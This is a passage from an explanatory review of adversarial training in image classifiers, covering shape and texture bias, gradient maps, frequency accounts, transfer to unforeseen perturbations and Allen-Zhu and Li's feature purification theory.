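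Shuffling had the opposite effect. The networks with the strongest adversarial training lost the most accuracy, as one would expect if they relied on the arrangement of parts. Some of this loss comes from weaker training in general. With a 4 × 4 grid on Caltech-256, accuracy was 51.50% for the clean-trained network, 33.41% for the underfitted control and 20.14% after PGD training at 8/255, so more than half of the drop also appears in the control.

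Adversarial training did not protect against every distortion. When Zhang and Zhu lowered the images' saturation level, which moves all pixels towards mid-grey, the performance of all the networks fell to a similar degree.

### A shape bias without shape neurons

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet itself. They trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with PGD at an ℓ2 limit of 3 and compared them with clean-trained versions. The first row of the table gives the shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures, and the other rows give accuracy on altered ImageNet pictures. Each cell gives the result for clean training first and adversarial training second.

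| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 26.39% → 65.32% | 25.08% → 65.56% | 22.20% → 70.36% |
| Stylised | 6.31% → 9.11% | 13.74% → 12.54% | 10.68% → 15.62% |
| Black and white | 20.08% → 35.25% | 43.48% → 44.55% | 16.96% → 53.89% |
| Silhouettes | 7.72% → 9.30% | 10.17% → 24.12% | 3.95% → 22.30% |
| Shuffled | 34.59% → 16.92% | 49.74% → 31.15% | 58.04% → 34.46% |

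For the altered pictures, Chen and colleagues used only originals that both versions of an architecture classified correctly, which avoids the problem of different picture sets in Zhang and Zhu's scores. The average shape bias rose from about 25% to 67%, but accuracy on stylised pictures hardly changed, and it fell for GoogLeNet. A large change in shape bias can therefore come with little change in the ability to recognise objects without their usual texture.

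They then looked for the source of the shape bias in the hidden layers. Their method, Network Dissection, compares where a neuron is active with the regions that people have labelled for about 1,400 concepts in the same pictures. A "neuron" here is one filter and its responses across the picture. The method labels each neuron with the concept whose regions best overlap its activity.

In GoogLeNet, adversarial training reduced the number of neurons for objects by 20% and for object parts by 26%, while increasing the number for colours by 102% and for textures by 34%. In AlexNet, it reduced the number of neurons for dogs by 30 and increased the number for sky by 40.

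Chen and colleagues also silenced one neuron at a time and counted how many shape decisions and texture decisions changed. In clean-trained AlexNet, silencing texture neurons changed almost twice as many texture decisions as shape decisions. In the adversarially trained version, it changed about the same number of each, and object and colour neurons had no strong bias either. Chen and colleagues call these neurons generalists that detect low-level features. The network's preference for shape may then come from how later layers combine these features, which silencing single neurons can't reveal.

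### Gradients that look like outlines

The gradient of a network's output with respect to the input shows which pixels would change the output most. Zhang and Zhu averaged this gradient over 100 noisy copies of each picture. The maps were noisy for networks trained on clean pictures. For adversarially trained networks, they were sparse and followed the contours of the object, even in stylised pictures.

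Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, warn against reading too much into such gradient maps. Some older methods for explaining networks produce sharp pictures by partly reconstructing the input, regardless of what the network's decision depends on. A gradient that looks like an outline therefore does not prove that the network uses the outline.

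They explain the clearer gradients by how close attacked pictures stay to the manifold of natural pictures. An attack moves a picture along the gradient, so if the result stays close to the manifold, the gradient should resemble a natural change. To estimate a picture's distance from the manifold, they trained a generative network to compress and reconstruct pictures, then measured the distance between the picture and its reconstruction. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold than those for clean-trained networks, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still.

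They conjecture that clean training tilts the decision boundary along directions in which the data hardly vary, so that the shortest way across it leads off the manifold, and that adversarial training removes this tilt. The conjecture fits poorly with Shamir and colleagues' claim that adversarial training only deepens the dimples in the boundary, because the shortest way out of a deeper dimple should still lead off the manifold. The evidence for the conjecture is a two-dimensional example.

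Kim, Seo and Jeon also tested whether the gradients identify the pixels that matter for classification. They set the pixels that had the largest gradients, or in another version the smallest, to a constant value. They then trained new networks on the altered images and measured how much accuracy fell. In most settings, stronger adversarial training gave gradients that ranked the pixels' importance better. The results show that the pixels with large gradients carry information about the class, but it is less certain whether the original network used them in the same way.

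### Does the cue-conflict test measure shape?

Style transfer doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared networks' accuracy on cue-conflict pictures with their accuracy on silhouettes and on edges alone. Recognition of the supposed texture was partly correlated with recognition of shape, which suggests that the textures include some shape. For example, a texture made from many bottles still contains the outlines of bottles. Recognition of the supposed shape was mainly correlated with recognition of edges and not with recognition of silhouettes.

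The two cues are also unequal. In a survey by Kim, Lee and colleagues, people identified the shape in 78% of cue-conflict pictures but the texture in only 42%. The texture also covers the background, which may increase its influence on networks. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks showed a weaker texture bias.

Another problem is that shape bias is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A network's shape bias can therefore rise just because it gets worse at recognising textures. Something like this happened when Kim, Lee and colleagues stored networks' weights with fewer and fewer bits. Shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose, although the networks were becoming less accurate and, on a new test, less sensitive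 to both shape and texture.

The new test, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate pictures. Shape pictures consist of white contours on black, and texture pictures of rearranged patches from inside the object. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 classes, half chosen for distinctive shapes and half for distinctive textures. Sensitivity to a cue depends on the rank $r_i$ that the network gives the right class for picture $i$, among all the classes it knows:

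$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A right answer counts 1 in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.1 in tenth. Shape preference is the sensitivity to shape divided by the sum of both sensitivities.

Kim, Lee and colleagues applied both tests to 12 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. Cue conflict showed a clear increase in shape preference over clean training (p = 0.00005). The new test showed no significant change (p = 0.49), and the networks didn't become more sensitive to either cue. But the null result isn't independent evidence that the shape bias is an artefact, because they assumed in advance that adversarial training shouldn't affect the preference and counted the result in favour of their test. When they ran two other published tests on the same networks, one showed a significant change in preference and the other didn't.

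Chen and colleagues' results on silhouettes also suggest that the shift towards shape isn't purely an artefact of measuring it as a ratio. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on silhouettes from 3.95% to 22.30%. It's less clear whether the network recognises whole shapes or merely depends less on detail inside the object.

Researchers disagree about whether clean-trained networks are biased towards texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how performance changed, which avoids forcing a choice between conflicting cues. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues' test also found little texture bias in clean-trained ResNet-50. Its texture preference was 0.49, close to an even balance, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict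 pictures. If clean-trained networks already use local shape, adversarial training can't be described simply as a move from texture to shape.

A high score on cue conflict doesn't guarantee that a network recognises large shapes either. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested networks on 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene are arranged to form an abstract shape. A clean-trained ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.71% of them. A version trained on stylised pictures, which is among the most shape-biased networks by the cue-conflict measure, identified it in only 14.32%.

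### Does relying on shape make a network robust?

Even if adversarial training increases reliance on shape, that reliance may be a side effect of robustness and not its cause. Zhang and Zhu's results show that a network can improve on stylised pictures without becoming more robust. On Tiny ImageNet, the network trained with FGM at 8/255 scored twice as high on stylised pictures as the clean-trained one but was no more robust to PGD. PGD training at 1/255 and at 8/255 gave almost the same stylised score, but accuracy under PGD was 0.18% for the first and 14.25% for the second.

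Accuracy on saturated pictures tracked robustness more closely, rising from 10.81% to 33.96% as the perturbation limit in PGD training on Tiny ImageNet rose from 1/255 to 8/255. Both tests are supposed to remove texture and keep shape, so the difference between their results suggests that another property matters more.

A stronger test would be to make a network rely on shape by some other means and then attack it. Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% by training it on stylised ImageNet. They tested this network on distortions such as noise and low contrast, and it did better than a clean-trained one in most cases, but they didn't attack it with FGM or PGD. Testing on distortions isn't a good substitute for such an attack. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained networks also had a strong shape bias, yet two of the three did worse than their clean-trained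 counterparts on a standard set of 15 distortions.

Chen and colleagues found that the network trained on stylised pictures, like the adversarially trained ResNet-50, had more colour and texture neurons and fewer object neurons than the clean-trained network. Further training on ordinary ImageNet restored a texture bias of 79.7% and reduced the number of texture neurons. The shift towards colour and texture neurons can therefore happen without adversarial training, and it can't explain adversarial robustness unless networks trained on stylised pictures are also robust.

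The kind of attack used in training also matters. Zhang and Zhu discuss networks trained against an attack that slightly shifts parts of the picture instead of changing pixel values. These networks were about as vulnerable to PGD as networks trained on clean images, and their gradient maps did not resemble those of networks trained against PGD.

### Suppressing faint detail

A rival account explains the change by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across a picture, and high frequencies are rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Texture consists largely of high frequencies, so a network that ignores them would seem less texture-biased even if it had learned nothing new about shape.

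Zhang and Zhu tested this on Caltech-256 by removing frequencies from the test pictures. The scores again count only pictures the network classified correctly before the change.

| Training | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Random frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.8% | 16.5% | 73.5% |
| Clean, underfitted | 14.5% | 17.6% | 62.2% |
| PGD | 71.1% | 3.6% | 73.4% |

The adversarially trained network led by 55 points when only low frequencies remained, but by at most 6 points on stylised pictures from the same dataset. The networks therefore differ much more in their response to frequency than to texture. The adversarially trained network lost its advantage when high frequencies remained instead or when information was removed at random, so it isn't simply more tolerant of missing information.

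Chen and colleagues found a possible mechanism in the filters. They measured roughness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. Adversarial training lowered the average from 110.20 to 63.59 in AlexNet and from 36.53 to 22.79 in GoogLeNet, but raised it slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.35 to 19.96. Adding random noise to pictures made the output of the first layer rougher in an AlexNet trained on clean pictures, but hardly changed it in an adversarially trained one. They conclude that smooth filters block pixel noise.

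Smoothness alone can't protect against an attacker, though. As with the linear classifier, the worst-case shift under an ℓ∞ limit depends on the sum of the absolute weights, however they are arranged. Suppose all the weights in a filter have the same magnitude. If they are all positive, the filter measures average brightness, and the attacker can shift its output by brightening every pixel. If the signs alternate like the squares of a chessboard, the filter measures fine detail, and a faint chessboard pattern can shift its output just as far.

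The advantage of a smooth filter must come from the picture. In natural pictures, gradual changes in brightness are usually much stronger than fine ones. If an object is 50 brightness levels darker than its background, an attack that changes each pixel by at most 8 levels can reduce the difference only to 34. If a texture varies by 3 levels around its average, the same attack can erase or reverse it. On this reading, high-frequency features are fragile because they are faint, which makes the frequency account a special case of the feature explanation. A high-contrast outline survives the attack even though it contains high frequencies, so a network that avoids faint detail may also appear shape-biased.

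A network can rely on shape without relying on low frequencies. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised pictures was strongly shape-biased but performed worse on blurred pictures than the clean-trained one, perhaps because it relied on sharp edges. Attacking this network with PGD would help decide between the two accounts. It should resist the attack if relying on shape is enough for robustness, but not if robustness depends on ignoring high frequencies.

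### Training on a simulated infant's view

Lu and colleagues changed what a network sees during training without attacking it. Their "developmental visual diet" imitates human vision from birth to the age of 25. Early in training the pictures are blurred, pale in colour and stripped of weak contrasts, and they gradually become normal. To remove weak contrasts, Lu and colleagues split a picture into its frequencies and delete every component weaker than a threshold. At a simulated age of $t$ months the threshold is

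$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)},$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the picture's strongest component and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the initial threshold, and $\lambda$ controls how fast it falls. They tried values of $\beta$ between 0.00005 and 0.0004, so even at the start a component had to be thousands of times weaker than the strongest one to disappear.

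On ecoset, a dataset of 1.5 million pictures, ordinary training gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. A balanced version of the diet raised the shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. A version with stronger early limits raised the shape bias to 0.90, which is within the human range. A network trained on ImageNet with the stronger diet identified 36.21% of the abstract shapes hidden in scenes, so its reliance on shape isn't confined to the cue-conflict test.

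The balanced network also resisted gradient attacks better than a clean-trained one. At the strongest setting tested, its accuracy was 39% under PGD, compared with 11% for the clean-trained network, and 40% compared with 17% under the ℓ∞ form of FGM. The attacks were probably mild, since PGD at the usual limits reduces clean-trained networks to almost 0%. Even so, the network never trained on attacked pictures, so the covering explanation does not obviously account for the gain, while the feature explanation does.

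It's less clear which change in features was responsible. Lu and colleagues trained further networks with only some parts of the diet. Removing weak contrasts alone raised the shape bias to 0.73, while blur alone gave 0.41. Removing weak contrasts also contributed most to robustness against attacks. These results favour the view that features are fragile because they are faint, rather than because they are high-frequency. But the comparison is somewhat biased against blur, because human contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than sharpness of vision, so the limits on contrast last longer in training. Since the same treatment raised both shape bias and robustness, the experiment can't show that one caused the other.

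Lu and colleagues also compared the diet with adversarial training at ℓ∞ limits of up to 4/255. The adversarially trained networks did well against gradient attacks, but networks trained on the balanced diet were about twice as accurate under impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels at random. They also took less than a quarter of the computing time to train. The two methods evidently protect against different things, even though both increase shape bias on the cue-conflict test.

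## Does the robustness extend to perturbations absent from training?

Networks with a similar preference for shape can resist quite different distortions, so shape bias alone doesn't show what networks learn from adversarial training. A more direct test is to attack a network with changes outside the perturbation set used in training. Strict covering predicts no protection against these changes, while the feature explanation predicts some. If networks learned to recognise shape in general from adversarial training, they should resist almost any change that leaves the shape visible.

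### Changing the norm on MNIST

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. They attacked it with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5 and with ℓ0 perturbations, which could change up to 12 pixels by any amount. They ran the same attacks on a network trained only on clean images and on one whose only defence was rounding every pixel to black or white.

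| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Clean training, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ at 0.3 | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |

Adversarial training gave some protection under ℓ2 but made the network more fragile under ℓ0. The median number of pixels needed to fool it was four, compared with nine for the clean-trained network.

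Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trace this pattern to the network's first layer, which learns threshold filters of the form

$$z = \max\{\alpha(x-\varepsilon),\,0\}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Most MNIST pixels are 0, and an ℓ∞ attacker can raise them only to ε, where the filter still outputs zero. An ℓ0 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past the filter's threshold. An ℓ∞ attacker with a larger limit can also push pixels past it, which is consistent with the collapse in this network's accuracy at limits of 0.4 and 0.5.

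Thresholds also make the weakness hard for gradient attacks to find, because the filter's gradient is zero below the threshold. In tests by Schott and colleagues, the network kept 88% accuracy under an ℓ2 version of PGD but only 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels. Training had produced a defence that suits nearly black-and-white pictures and depends little on what digits look like. Photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, so this failure may be weak evidence about networks trained on them.

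### Is failure under another norm overfitting?

Schott and colleagues conclude that the network "overfits" the ℓ∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that it did what it was trained to do, because the best boundary under one norm can be a poor one under another. Their Theorem 1 shows this for two classes on concentric spheres with radii $r_1 < r_2$ in $d$ dimensions.

The best ℓ2 boundary is the sphere halfway between them, at a distance of $(r_2-r_1)/2$ from each. To find a point on the best ℓ∞ boundary, start at the north pole of the inner sphere, $q = (0,\dots,0,r_1)$. Points within an ℓ∞ distance Δ of a centre form a cube, so rest a cube with sides of length 2Δ on the pole, centred at $m = (0,\dots,0,r_1+\Delta)$. Every other point of the cube is farther from the origin than $q$, so the cube touches the inner sphere only there. Now enlarge it until its top corners, such as $(\Delta,\dots,\Delta,r_1+2\Delta)$,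 reach the outer sphere:

$$(d-1)\Delta^2 + (r_1+2\Delta)^2 = r_2^2.$$

The centre $m$ is then at ℓ∞ distance Δ from both spheres, which puts it on the ℓ∞ boundary. Expanding the square gives $(d+3)\Delta^2 + 4r_1\Delta = r_2^2 - r_1^2$, and therefore

$$\Delta \le \sqrt{\frac{r_2^2-r_1^2}{d+3}}.$$

Since $m$ lies directly above $q$, Δ is also the ℓ2 distance between them. The ℓ∞ boundary therefore comes within a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$ of the inner sphere, while the halfway sphere, the best ℓ2 boundary, stays a fixed distance away as $d$ grows. With radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the equation gives Δ ≈ 0.033, compared with 0.15 for the halfway sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks for ℓ∞ robustness on this task and report that ℓ2 attacks succeeded with smaller perturbations as the dimension grew.

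The example doesn't prove that the two norms must conflict, though. On the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, the spheres are only $0.3/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.013$ apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so no boundary can protect every point against ℓ∞ perturbations larger than about 0.0067. The halfway sphere already achieves this limit. The ℓ∞ boundary is better only at points where the spheres are farther apart in the ℓ∞ norm, such as the poles. It comes very close to the inner sphere only near points where a few coordinates account for most of the length. In a random direction, it stays about 0.145 away.

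Khoury and Hadfield-Menell are still right that "overfitting" is the wrong word. It normally means failure on new data from the same problem, and the MNIST network resisted 88% of ℓ∞ attacks on test digits. But their reply shows only that training did not fail at the ℓ∞ problem. A network can solve that problem correctly in a way that has nothing to do with the shape of a digit, and here the solution left the network less robust to ℓ0 attacks than a network with no defence.

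### A feature that is robust under one norm and fragile under another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to ℓ∞ attacks can conflict with robustness to ℓ1 attacks, which are limited in the sum of their absolute changes. They use the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where one strong feature equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $d$ weak features have mean $\eta y$. If the ℓ∞ limit is $2\eta$ and the ℓ1 limit is 2, every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

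An ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget to reverse the strong feature. On inputs labelled $+1$, this makes the strong feature $-1$ with probability $p$ and leaves the weak features with mean $+\eta$. An ℓ∞ attacker can produce exactly the same distribution from inputs labelled $-1$ by raising every weak feature by $2\eta$. Since the two groups have opposite labels, the share a classifier labels correctly in one equals the share it mislabels in the other. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the error rates under the two attacks add up to at least 100%.

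Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation set. With the earlier values of $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time under the ℓ∞ attack and never under the ℓ1 attack. A classifier that adds up the weak features stays 99.9% accurate under the ℓ1 attack, which can lower their sum of about 300 by only 2, but its accuracy falls to 0.1% under the ℓ∞ attack.

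The same thing happens in any linear classifier. When perturbations are limited to size $\varepsilon$, the largest shift in its score is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ under the ℓ∞ norm, but $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ under ℓ2 and $\varepsilon\max_i|w_i|$ under ℓ1.

Training against ℓ∞ perturbations favours a few large weights, while training against ℓ1 perturbations favours many small ones. ℓ2 training falls between the two, so one would expect its robustness to extend best to other norms.

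Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar conflict between ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. They arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. A network can ignore those positions and use only the weak features, or it can rely on the strong feature and fail when the attacker moves it. The average error is at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt N)$. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N = 49$. These data models are far simpler than photographs, so the proofs show that a conflict is possible but not that it occurs in real data.

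### Training against several kinds of perturbation

Tramèr and Boneh measured the conflict on CIFAR-10 by training the same wide network against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, ℓ1 changes of 2000/255 (about 7.8), and rotations of up to 30° with shifts of up to three pixels. They also trained on combinations of these, including with a "max" strategy in which each training step uses whichever attack raises the loss most.

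The network trained only on ℓ1 perturbations kept 53.4% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, compared with 71.0% for the network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations and 0% for the one trained on clean images. This transfer is hard to reconcile with strict covering, because an ℓ∞ perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 4/255 has an ℓ1 size of about 48, six times the limit used in training. Transfer from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 was weaker. When the attacker could choose between the two norms for each image, the ℓ∞-trained network classified 16.4% of images correctly and the ℓ1-trained network 53.1%.

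Training on ℓ∞ perturbations gave almost no robustness to rotations and shifts, and training on rotations and shifts gave none to ℓ∞ perturbations. Under rotations and shifts, the ℓ∞-trained network had about 9% accuracy, compared with 5.9% for the clean-trained network and about 83% for the network trained on rotations and shifts, which had 0% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations. A slightly rotated picture keeps its outlines, so these results count against the idea that adversarial training teaches networks about shape in general.

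Training on both kinds of attack helped, with a modest loss of accuracy. Against an attacker free to choose ℓ∞ or ℓ1, the max strategy gave 61.1%, compared with at best 66.2% from the separately trained networks. Against ℓ∞ or rotation, it gave 65.7%, compared with at best 71.0%. Both networks trained with the max strategy classified all their attacked training pictures correctly. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these networks may have memorised more because they learned no features robust to both attacks.

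Training against each type of perturbation separately also left networks more vulnerable to combinations of them. An attacker who combined a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes had a smaller effect, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing two such norms gives an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, so the small drop suggests that the network is close to linear near the data.

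On MNIST, training against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together largely failed. The network again learned thresholds, which protected it against ℓ∞ perturbations but only masked the gradient for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%.

Researchers still have to train networks to resist attacks under several norms. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on second-order statistics of the weights to an existing method for multi-norm training. It reports the best accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who may choose any of three norms, under two sets of limits on the size of the change. The stricter set allows ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5 and ℓ1 changes of up to 12.

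### Attacks nobody trained against

A wider test needs attacks unlike those used in training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one of eight attacks with a set limit on its size. Besides attacks bounded in the three norms, they used elastic warping, changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, fog, snow, and striped patterns called Gabor noise. An algorithm optimises each attack to cause errors. For snow, it adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and the optimised flakes are fainter than random ones but cause more errors.

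Attacks of such different kinds have no common scale, so Kang and colleagues compare a network's accuracy with what training against the same attack can achieve. For attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$, the score is

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k \text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_k \text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)},$$

where ATA is the best accuracy that networks trained against $A$ reached at that size. The last column of the table averages this score over the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ limits are in brightness levels, and the ℓ2 limits are larger because they measure the total change to the picture.

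| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ at 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞ at 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ at 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ at 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 at 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| ℓ2 at 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. Their table shows more benefit than that suggests, since ℓ∞ training at 4 tripled the average score. But the result was still less than half of what training on each attack would have given, and the average includes ℓ1 and JPEG changes, which are closer to the training attacks than fog or snow.

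Protection on photographs also seems to fade gradually beyond the trained limit, rather than collapse suddenly as it does on MNIST. Training with a limit of one brightness level raised the ℓ∞ score from 7.3 to 46.4, even though most of the six test sizes were probably larger.

Beyond a limit of about 8, stronger ℓ∞ training lowered the unforeseen score. Lower clean accuracy can explain only part of this drop, because between limits of 4 and 32 clean accuracy fell by about a sixth, while the unforeseen score fell by a quarter and the ℓ2 score by more than two fifths. The networks had specialised in resisting ℓ∞ perturbations. Training on ℓ2 transferred better, as the linear classifier suggests it should. At a limit of 2,400, it beat ℓ∞ training at 16 by 13 points and had slightly higher clean accuracy.

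Comparisons between many published networks look more favourable. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested robust networks under 23 shifts in the data and six kinds of attack not used in training. Robustness often fell sharply, but across 706 networks they found an almost perfect linear relation between robustness in the usual test and robustness under many of the shifts. This may be compatible with the results of Kang's team, because the 706 networks differ in architecture, data and training method. Improvements of those kinds may help against all perturbations, while raising ε within one training method increases robustness to one attack but reduces it to others.

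More recent work finds the same lopsided transfer across a larger range of attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks, including "semantic" ones that imitate natural corruptions instead of staying within a norm bound. It measures how three further passes of training against one attack change accuracy under each of the others. Training against ℓp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce ℓp robustness. The changes summed to −0.355, a net loss. Such brief retraining mostly measures how easily a network loses protection it already has, so training on all the attacks from the start could give better results.

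### Fog, blur and other natural corruptions

Natural corruptions are usually milder than attacks because they aren't chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-C, a set of 15 distortions that includes fog, several kinds of blur and random noise. Adversarial training raised AlexNet's average accuracy from 35.06% to 44.94%, but lowered GoogLeNet's from 58.27% to 38.76% and ResNet-50's from 56.92% to 48.80%.

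These averages combine distortions as different as blur, which removes fine detail, and fog, which mainly weakens contrast. In Zhang and Zhu's tests, adversarial training helped greatly when only low frequencies remained, but gave no clear advantage when all pixels were moved towards mid-grey. Adversarially trained networks would show this pattern if they relied on coarse, high-contrast features, because losing fine detail would affect them little, while fog would weaken the features they use.

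### What partial transfer implies

Strict covering can't explain why adversarial training protects against ℓ∞ perturbations six times larger in ℓ1 norm than any used in training, and general shape learning can't explain why the trained networks fail on rotated images. Two weaker accounts are consistent with both results.

In the dimpled-manifold model of Shamir and colleagues, deeper dimples should help against any change that leads off the data manifold, whichever norm limits it, but not against a small rotation, which turns one natural picture into another. The model explains specialisation less well, because stronger ℓ∞ training should not have lowered the ℓ2 score from 73.6 to 41.9 if it only deepened the dimples.

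The feature explanation accounts for specialisation more easily, provided that "robust" always means robust to a particular perturbation set. Training with a small perturbation limit removes faint features that are fragile under many attacks, while a large limit pushes the network towards the few features that survive the training attack, and these may be fragile under another norm. But this explanation can fit almost any pattern of transfer after the fact. It would gain more support if researchers measured which features a network uses and used them to predict correctly, before running the attacks, which new perturbations it will resist.

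## What does adversarial training change in a network simple enough to analyse?

Nobody can list every feature that a network trained on photographs uses, so it is hard to predict the network's robustness from its features. In a small network trained on artificial data, mathematicians can follow each neuron's weights through training and prove what happens to them, as Allen-Zhu and Li did in 2020 for a network with one hidden layer. In their account, called feature purification, clean training leaves a faint, fragile mixture of features in each neuron's weights, and adversarial training removes most of it.

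### Inputs made from a few hidden features

Each input in the model combines a few features from a long list:

$$x = \mathbf{M}z + \xi.$$

The features are the columns $\mathbf{M}_1,\dots,\mathbf{M}_d$ of the matrix $\mathbf{M}$, called the dictionary. They are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and there are as many of them as input values. The hidden vector $z$ gives the strength of each feature in the input, and $\xi$ is noise. About $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are non-zero, where $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt d$. Each non-zero entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size lies between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1, often near the lower end.

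The label depends on a weighted sum of the features:

$$y = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j w^\star_j z_j\Big),$$

where all the weights $w^\star_j$ have roughly the same size.

Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 25$, every active feature has strength 0.2 or −0.2, and every $w^\star_j$ is 1 or −1. An input without noise then has length 1, and the weighted sum typically has an absolute value of about 1. The theorems hold for large $d$ and ignore constant factors, so these numbers only indicate the scale of each effect.

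### Why thresholds help

A linear classifier that computes this weighted sum from $x$ classifies every noiseless clean input correctly. But an attacker can shift the sum by 1 by changing each of the 10,000 features by 0.0001 in the harmful direction. This perturbation has length only $0.0001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, or $1/\sqrt d$. Allen-Zhu and Li state that no linear classifier can withstand perturbations of this order. Noise also accumulates across the features. Noise of length 1 changes each feature by only about 0.01, but it changes the sum by as much as the signal does.

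A better classifier ignores every feature whose measured strength is below 0.1, or $1/(2\sqrt k)$. An attacker with a limit of 0.02 can't raise an absent feature to this threshold, so only changes to the 25 active features matter. The best attack changes each of them by 0.004, which shifts the sum by 0.1. If the sums are roughly normally distributed, this reverses about 8% of the answers, whereas an attack of the same length on the linear classifier shifts the sum by 2 and reverses about 95%.

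In general, the thresholding classifier resists perturbations well below $1/\sqrt k = 0.2$. No classifier can do much better, because a perturbation of length 0.4 can reverse the sign of an active feature, which produces another natural input whose correct label may be different.

The network that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse can represent such a classifier. It has $m$ hidden neurons, slightly more than $d$, and computes

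$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m \Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_i,x\rangle - b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-\langle w_i,x\rangle - b)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max\{u,0\}$. A neuron contributes nothing until the match between its weights $w_i$ and the input exceeds the bias $b$ in size. If each neuron's weights pointed along a single feature, the network would be close to the thresholding classifier. That network would also fit the clean data, so the clean training objective doesn't rule it out. Whether training reaches it depends on gradient descent.

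### How neurons specialise

The weights start as small random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, so each neuron matches some features better than others by chance. In most neurons, the best match is at most about $\sigma_0\sqrt{2\ln d}$, which is 4.29 standard deviations for $d = 10{,}000$. A small share of neurons have exactly one slightly better match, for example one above 4.31 standard deviations and all others below 4.30.

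Allen-Zhu and Li set the bias between the two levels. A lucky neuron then fires on inputs that contain its best-matching feature at full strength, but rarely on others. Each gradient step strengthens that match faster than the rest, and gradually increasing the bias keeps its other matches from catching up. The network's accuracy stays near 50% throughout this phase.

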